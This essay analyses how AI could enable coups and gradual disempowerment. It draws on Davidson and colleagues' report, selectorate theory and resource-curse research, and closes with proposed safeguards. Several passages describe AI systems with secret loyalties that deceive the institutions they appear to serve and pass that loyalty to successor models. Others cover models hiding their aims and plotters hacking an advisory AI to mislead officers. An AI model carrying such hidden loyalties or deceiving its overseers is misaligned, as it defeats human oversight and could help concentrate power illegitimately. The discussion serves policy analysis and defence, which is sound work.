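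Counting only the people who have to help leaves out those who only have to stand aside. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) explains how a minority of an army can win a coup, and Davidson summarises the argument in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory. If nobody objects, they do win. Davidson thinks that control of a tenth of a country's military AI could be enough if the rest did nothing.

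Unlike people, copies of an AI model also do not decide independently whether to refuse an order. A hundred robots running the same model make something close to a single decision. If the model has a 5% chance of refusing, there is about a 95% chance that none of the robots refuses, and a plotter who can test the model beforehand can avoid even that risk. But if the model reliably refuses illegal orders, all hundred robots would refuse.

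### Three risk factors

Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could remove the need for human helpers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, secretly loyal to someone, or so capable that whoever has sole access to them can outmanoeuvre everyone else.

AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of government has ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and engineers would struggle to write a better rule than obedience because laws, orders and ethics sometimes conflict. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

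An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the government or the army uses. Davidson and colleagues thought that any deception developers could train into models in 2025 would be basic and easy to discover. They worry about a time when one developer's AI is far better than the AI its auditors use.

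Exclusive access matters because it could let a few people command a large amount of work. The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a model as capable as a human expert, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

| Risk factor | Who could best exploit it | Source of their advantage | Main obstacle |
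|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A head of government or a senior general | Authority over officials, soldiers and what the state buys | Others can see it happening and object |
| Hidden loyalty | A company's leaders, or possibly a foreign spy agency | Control over how models are trained | Someone may discover it, even years later |
| Exclusive access | A company's leaders, or a head of government who has taken over AI development | First use of the newest models | Rivals with models nearly as good |

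A company's leaders would have the hardest task. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use them, and armies buy from many suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could replace the many suppliers. But an automated army would still use hundreds of different systems, and the company's leaders would have to make them loyal in secret, whereas a president can ask for loyal machines in public. Military contractors might have people or less powerful AI check the designs that the company's models produced. A plotter would also have to worry that someone might test an old copy of the model with better methods five years later.

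Companies have internal checks, but these also depend on people. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The employees could overrule the board because OpenAI could not function without them. In this case they supported the chief executive, but a chief executive with a workforce of AI systems might not need employees' support. At Anthropic, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Nobody yet knows whether the founders or the trust would prevail in a serious dispute.

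### Soldiers and autocrats

Autocrats already have good reason to fear the people who protect them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Svolik attributes part of this pattern to what rulers must give soldiers in return for repression. A ruler who expects mass protests needs an army able and willing to suppress them. But an army with enough weapons and independence to do so can also demand money, a say in policy or the ruler's job. In Egypt in 2011, President Hosni Mubarak sent the army into the streets against protesters. The generals announced that they would not use force against the people, and less than two weeks later they took power.

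A ruler could use machines to suppress protests without giving them a share of power, but would still need people to train, update and repair them. Few rulers could check that work personally, so the bargaining power that generals have now might pass to a few engineers and security officials. These people could conspire more easily than the officers they replaced because there would be fewer of them.

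A ruler would still have some advantages over the engineers. Engineers do not command troops who are personally loyal to them, and a ruler can divide the work among agencies that watch one another. Autocrats have long divided their armed forces in this way. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a National Guard separate from its army. A ruler might also use a second AI system to monitor the engineers, but would then depend on whoever controlled that system.

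AI therefore seems more certain to reduce the power of soldiers than to increase that of rulers. It could make a ruler less safe for a while, because officers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to act against the ruler while they still command troops.

Davidson nevertheless thinks it worryingly likely that leaders of countries such as China and Russia will use AI to make their control complete, since they have already removed most of the checks on their power. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell them powerful AI, or sell only models that will not help centralise power. Davidson expects this to delay them at most, because China will develop its own systems and sell them to other autocracies.

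### How an elected leader could do it

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office ten months later. AI systems doing the same jobs would not have resigned unless someone had trained them to refuse.

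Davidson and colleagues describe a popular president who installs AI throughout the executive branch and orders it to put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, which leaves more posts for AI to fill. Courts allow the change, perhaps because no law forbids replacing staff with AI.

The president could then do a great deal without giving an obviously illegal order. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, tax inspectors and prosecutors could examine every opponent's accounts and leave supporters alone. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission would be more serious, since its job is to resist pressure from whoever is in power.

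At some point a court would probably rule against the president. American judges have no force of their own, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the executive branch's Justice Department. In the past, a president who defied the courts had to worry that officials and soldiers might not go along, but fewer of them would now be in a position to refuse.

Control of military robots would remove most of the remaining risk for the president. American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution and must disobey clearly illegal orders. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but is not confident that the text forbids one. A president could argue that drones have always followed orders and that the commander-in-chief gives them.

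### How likely it is

Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He thinks a few companies will probably control very powerful AI, and that their leaders or the government will probably try to gain some power from it. He doubts that anyone will attempt an outright seizure of power, or that an attempt would succeed. If each of these last two steps has a 40% probability, the probability of both is 16%. Davidson adds that the total should perhaps be higher because both a president and a company might try.

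A more detailed estimate, in *Paths to extreme power concentration* by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what the people controlling it intend. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

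The estimates concern different events, so the gap between 10% and 23% does not mean the two writers disagree. Both are personal judgements, and there is no record of past AI-enabled coups to check them against. The ranking of the routes has a better basis, because heads of government already control armies, while companies do not.

### Objections and replies

The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, as well as robots that can replace soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that AI may never become that good at skills such as persuasion. Progress so far has been uneven. Davidson expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, because developers cannot automatically score a political plan.

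Hacking has advanced much further. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) reports that AI now finds so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to repair them fast enough. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A government website is much easier to break into than a weapons system, and the report's main hacking scenario also requires an army that has already replaced many soldiers with robots. In another scenario, however, the plotters hack only the AI system that officers consult for advice, and use it to tell them all that the coup has already succeeded. An elected leader with openly loyal AI might not need brilliant advice, since the strategy would be fairly obvious.

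Competition between developers is a better reason for optimism. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly and that spreading it widely is the best protection against concentrated power. If the president's opponents have AI as good as the president's, they can use it to plan their resistance.

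Davidson and his co-authors reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed. A government could also merge the rival developers into one project. Competition offers little protection against machines that openly obey one leader, because an opposition with an excellent model still cannot install it on the army's robots.

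Fear of falling behind a rival could push armies to adopt AI quickly, even though they tend to adopt new technology slowly and worry about foreign sabotage. Plotters might also need only a small part of the armed forces. An elected leader could make much progress toward seizing power by automating civilian agencies before the army changed at all.

Potential plotters may also fear their own AI. A company that could build a secretly loyal model would know that models can hide their aims, and might wonder whether this one was doing so to the company too. Davidson doubts this would stop many people, because companies already release models despite some risk of misalignment.

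A more basic objection is that the scenario assumes its conclusion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's online summary, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), sets out three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. Accepting the second step means accepting most of the third, because sole control of superhuman AI is already enormous power. The report does argue for the second step separately, citing the small number of developers, the rising cost of training and the authority that executives and presidents already have. These are good reasons to expect that few people will control the best AI, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody else will have anything close to it. The objection is much less damaging to the case of the elected leader, who starts with lawful command of the army and needs only obedient machines.

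### Safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors propose rules on how governments may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and wider access to the most capable models. They also advise governments to avoid a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

Under the proposed rules, government AI would follow the law and refuse to serve a party's interests, and no one person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officers, or a court might be able to veto them. More tentatively, the report suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. These rules depend on courts and legislators that the leader does not control, because otherwise the leader can rewrite the rules or decide what they mean.

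Obedience to the law also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and that an army of machines that always enforced existing law might make such changes impossible. Davidson admitted that he had not thought much about this. He suggested that one way to settle unclear cases would be for AI to predict how Supreme Court judges would rule in good faith.

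Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that produced it. They offer little protection against a chief executive who can dismiss them, or against a president if they report only to the president. Ordinary security measures, such as having several people review every change to a model, can stop junior employees and foreign spies without any independent institution, but are much weaker against someone who can order everyone to skip them.

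The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how the army uses their systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier's model has a 20% chance of obeying an order to attack parliament, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the plotter gets what is needed |
|---|---|
| One supplier for the whole army | 20% |
| Three suppliers, and the plotter needs all of them | 0.2³ ≈ 0.8% |
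| Three suppliers, and any one is enough | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% |
| Two suppliers' models in each robot, and both must agree | 0.2² = 4% |

Buying robots from three suppliers makes a coup more likely if the other suppliers' systems do nothing while one supplier's robots surround parliament. Davidson's idea avoids this problem by letting one company's model control a robot while another company's model can shut it down. An autocrat might also want this arrangement as protection against rebellious generals, but would probably keep a way to override both models.

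Sharing access means giving the best models, or at least records of how others use them, to legislators from all major parties, auditors and civil society. This prevents a president or chief executive from being the only person with expert advice on a crisis. Sharing access depends on having an opposition and a legislature with some independence, so it would do very little in China or Saudi Arabia. Wider access also makes it easier for criminals to misuse the models, so the report recommends restricting military and hacking capabilities to a few bodies that monitor one another.

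Measures to prevent one group from seizing power can help another do so. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. A law that lets a regulator take over a dangerous laboratory, for instance, should also specify who can remove the laboratory from the regulator's control.

A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors answer that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and others would resist losing their access or their vote. They also argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. That argument looks less reassuring now that the Pentagon has punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits.

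Companies adopted a few of these ideas in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that tells them never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have always required. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's main public models, and the company can rewrite it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help detect tampering if they have access to the training process.

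Governments have done less, and none appears to have adopted a binding limit on how much military AI one person may command. The White House commitment of September leaves audits to the companies' own boards, as Görgen points out. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies' plan for a national structure to govern themselves. That plan has a similar weakness, because the companies' executives are among the people the safeguards are meant to restrain.

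## Whether rulers who no longer need people still answer to them

Citizens could also lose their hold over a government gradually, without a coup. Governments have long had to bargain with the people who pay their taxes, staff their offices and fight their wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states working for their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even the autocrats who once ruled South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both countries later became democracies. If AI does most of the work and the fighting, rulers will have less reason to bargain.

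### Why the number of supporters matters

Political scientists can use selectorate theory to work out how such a ruler might behave. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) assumes that leaders want to stay in power, and describes every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, S is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules but may be close to half of S. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members, and W a few dozen officials and generals.

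Leaders win support with public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which go only to their coalition of supporters. The rule of law is a public good, while bribes and state-granted monopolies are private ones. Suppose a leader can either spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or give the money to the coalition in cash. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the figures for coalitions of 100 and 10, and the other two rows use the same calculation.

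| Winning coalition (W) | Cash for each supporter | Public good for each supporter | What supporters prefer | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | $20 | Public good | $20 |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | Either | $20 or nothing |
| 20 | $50 | $20 | Cash | Nothing |
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Cash | Nothing |

If AI takes over the work of 80 people in a coalition of 100, the ruler needs only the remaining 20, who would each rather have $50 in cash than a $20 benefit that everyone receives. In a country of 10,000 people, the other 9,980 then lose that benefit, even though the ruler is no greedier than before.

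A smaller coalition also makes its members easier to please. A supporter who defects to a challenger has only a W/S chance of keeping a place in the new coalition. With a selectorate of 1,000, that chance falls from 10% when W is 100 to 2% when W is 20, so supporters will accept less and the ruler can keep more. This second effect would disappear if AI shrank the selectorate in the same proportion.

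AI could also have the opposite effect by making public goods cheaper. If AI doctors and teachers meant that $1,000 bought services worth $60 to each person, even a coalition of 20 would prefer the services to splitting the money and getting $50 each. But providing cheap healthcare is safer for a ruler than allowing a free press.

The theory also predicts that leaders who mainly fear a revolt will widen their coalition, while those who mainly fear a coup will shrink it (Smith 2022). A ruler whose machines could put down any protest would have only insiders to fear, and so would have a reason to shrink the coalition further.

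The evidence for the theory is disputed. In a 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claimed that most of the effects of democracy come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's statistical method credited coalition size with effects it shares with democracy. When they controlled for democracy directly, most of the important findings disappeared. For example, a larger coalition had seemed to increase government spending, but in the corrected estimate it reduced spending. The reasoning about the $1,000 may still be sound. But if much of democracy's effect comes from other features, such as political habits, citizens might lose less from a shrinking coalition than the theory predicts.

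### What oil money did to governments

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people's work. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies, and suggest watching for budgets that start to resemble those of oil states.

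Many political scientists believe that income from natural resources harms a country's politics, an effect known as the "resource curse". In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Ross tested three explanations. Oil money may let rulers keep taxes low and buy support, it may pay for stronger security forces, or it may produce growth without the education and specialised jobs that tend to accompany democracy. Income from AI could plausibly have all three effects.

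Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries cannot show what oil does to any one of them, since oil states may be autocratic for reasons that predate the oil. They followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with weaker democracy or fewer complete transitions to it. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect. Thad Dunning's research, described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, although Venezuela has since become an autocracy.

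Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo obscured a change in the 1970s by treating the years since 1800 as one period. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry. Oil wealth hindered transitions to democracy only after that. If they are right, the important factor for AI is how much of the profit reaches the ruler, and a country that merely buys AI from abroad would get little of it.

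The dispute continues, but in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) considers it well established that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last. The evidence that it brings down working democracies is much weaker.

Oil might help autocrats in particular because it lets them do without a productive population, as in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model of press freedom. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) applies similar reasoning to free speech and assembly, and includes foreign aid as well as oil. In data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994, rulers who relied on a small coalition of supporters and faced growing unrest allowed fewer freedoms five years later if they had more of this income. An extra 10% of GDP from oil or aid lowered the study's index of freedom and openness by about a fifth of a standard deviation.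 This income had no clear effect where coalitions were large. However, oil went with fewer freedoms in small-coalition countries even when unrest was declining, so fear of revolt cannot fully explain the pattern.

Autocrats with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had one ruler for decades and resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a long rebellion. An autocrat with an automated police force might fear revolt less and so have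 less reason to share.

Norway avoided the resource curse without any such threat. It was already a stable democracy with capable officials, little corruption and a critical press when companies found oil there. It has saved much of the oil income in a public fund, which held more than $1.7 trillion by early 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. Norway's example is encouraging for democracies that have good institutions before the money arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their experience cannot show whether those institutions would last if the state no longer needed people to do these things.

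### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues examine what would happen if states stopped needing people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its people educated and productive. If its police and soldiers were automated, it would not have to worry about them refusing orders or siding with protesters. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might struggle to understand them, let alone challenge them.

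Nobody has to intend this outcome. Ministers could automate one office at a time because AI is cheaper, takes no bribes and keeps the country competitive with its rivals. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might live well, with less crime and better services. They would still vote, but politicians would depend on AI for advice that few people could check, and protests would matter less to a state that did not need the protesters' cooperation. In the worst version, people could no longer secure even food and shelter. Either version could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, because the state's interests could still move away from those of its citizens.

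Drago and Laine define the intelligence curse as what happens when states and companies can get what they want from AI and lose their reason to spend money on people. They argue that a government that does not need educated workers gets little back from funding schools, so the common reply that parents will always want human teachers does not explain who would pay for them. They think this curse could be stronger than the oil curse because AI does not run out and can replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil-rich ruler still needs.

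They also cite a precedent in which technology changed how many people a ruler needed. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

The two works differ on who gains. Drago and Laine mostly expect power to pass to the people who control AI, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that no human group ends up in charge, because competition forces even the owners of AI to leave decisions to machines they cannot understand. Laws on ownership and voting might help against a small elite, but they would do less against a system that nobody controls.

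Both arguments are strongest for AI that can do nearly everything, including physical work. Partial automation could give some workers more leverage, since a strike by electricians would hurt more if every office depended on data centres. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because millions of people who see their jobs disappearing could vote or strike against further automation, though they would have to act before they lost the power to do so.

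A state that stopped depending on its citizens would come to depend on whoever supplied its AI, which would make developers harder to constrain. Suppose a safety problem calls for AI companies to halt business for a month. If those companies provide 2% of the government's annual revenue, the government would lose less than 0.2% of that revenue. If they provide 40%, it would lose more than 3%, and government services that rely on their AI would also stop.

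### Votes and ownership

One objection is that people do not owe their rights only to being useful. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, but they vote, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This shows that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, although pensioners are an imperfect comparison. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and pensioners are a minority whom a productive majority can afford to support.

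Voting rights may even be designed to outlast the conditions that led rulers to grant them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that the rich extended the vote when they feared revolution because people would not have believed a promise alone to share wealth. The rich could break that promise once the threat had passed, but taking back the vote would be much harder.

The interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi raised a similar objection in December 2025 with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asking why anyone would roll back rights that people had campaigned for decades to win. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably keep elections, but thought elections might come to decide much less. In her example, biased AI systems run by technology companies help parties choose candidates, who compete to offer an unemployed public the most generous handouts,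 while a small group of company owners settles foreign policy and investment. Voters are getting richer and see little reason to object. This scenario depends on every serious party accepting the same companies' influence, and a new party could campaign against the companies if it could still reach voters.

Another protection would be to give everyone a share of the income from AI, through a public fund or stock in the companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution by the state could backfire, because a government that supports its citizens financially, instead of relying on their taxes, has less need for their cooperation and more power over them. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

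Alaska has a small version of such a fund, built on oil revenue, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but most payments since have been below what the old formula would have paid. A dividend that depends on yearly decisions by politicians is therefore easy to cut, even where recipients can vote. Shares that each citizen owned outright would be harder to take away, although courts would still need to protect that ownership, and poor people might sell their shares early.

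### Citizens with AI of their own

AI can also make officials easier to check. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a Brazilian project from 2016 whose software, Rosie, searched politicians' expense claims for suspicious payments and published the results. Few volunteers would have had time to read so many claims. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions improved their knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. This improvement is useful, but it gives no reason to expect AI to make voters much better informed than search engines already have.

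Groups may gain more than individuals. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which a language model read people's written opinions and drafted statements that the whole group could support. People preferred these to statements written by humans, and the exercise helped them reach common ground. Hadshar thinks tools like this could help a majority organise faster than it ever has. They would be most valuable during the transition, when people still have jobs and votes to bargain with.

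The same technology also makes it cheaper to watch citizens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Page points out that AI could monitor everyone for a fraction of what that cost. Even with equally good models, governments would have an advantage over citizens, because a government can send the police after a dissident it finds, while a citizen who exposes a corrupt minister needs a court, an election or a newspaper to do anything about it.

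### What citizens of each regime stand to lose

Citizens of democracies have more influence to lose than citizens of autocracies, but they are less likely to lose it just because the government automates its work. Electoral law sets the size of a democracy's winning coalition, so a president who replaces civil servants with AI still needs as many votes to win the next election. In an autocracy, the coalition consists of the people the ruler cannot do without, so it shrinks whenever a machine can replace one of its generals or officials.

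Democracies can also write citizens' claims into law while citizens still have leverage. A constitution could guarantee everyone a share of AI income, for example, or require that people rather than machines run elections. The veto points that make it hard to pass AI laws would then make such guarantees hard to repeal. Someone would still have to enforce them, though, and formal checks can weaken without any change to the constitution, as the recent decline of Congress's power over the president shows.

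In autocracies, the limits on rulers are mostly informal. Strikes, riots and unwilling police can make a dictator back down, but no court will enforce the concession afterwards. Drago and Laine therefore expect autocracies to do worse than democracies. They accept that fear of revolt produced welfare states in the Gulf, but argue that a regime can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat of revolt. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse.

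Performance legitimacy might still restrain some autocrats. The Chinese Communist Party has based much of its claim to rule on growth, and for most families growth has meant better jobs. If AI produced the growth without the jobs, the party could try to replace wages with payments from the state. The Gulf monarchies suggest that this can work for a long time. Foreigners, who have no political rights, make up nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, while citizens receive generous benefits and have little say in government. But the Emirates have a great deal of oil for about a million citizens, many of whom have secure government jobs, while China would have to support more than a billion people.

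Much would depend on which jobs AI takes over first. Drago and Laine expect office work to go before physical work, because robots are less advanced. An autocrat might then face large numbers of unemployed graduates for some years while still relying on human police, some of whom would have unemployed children. Citizens would be in a good position to win pensions or a share of AI profits during those years, but a ruler who later automated the police could take these away.
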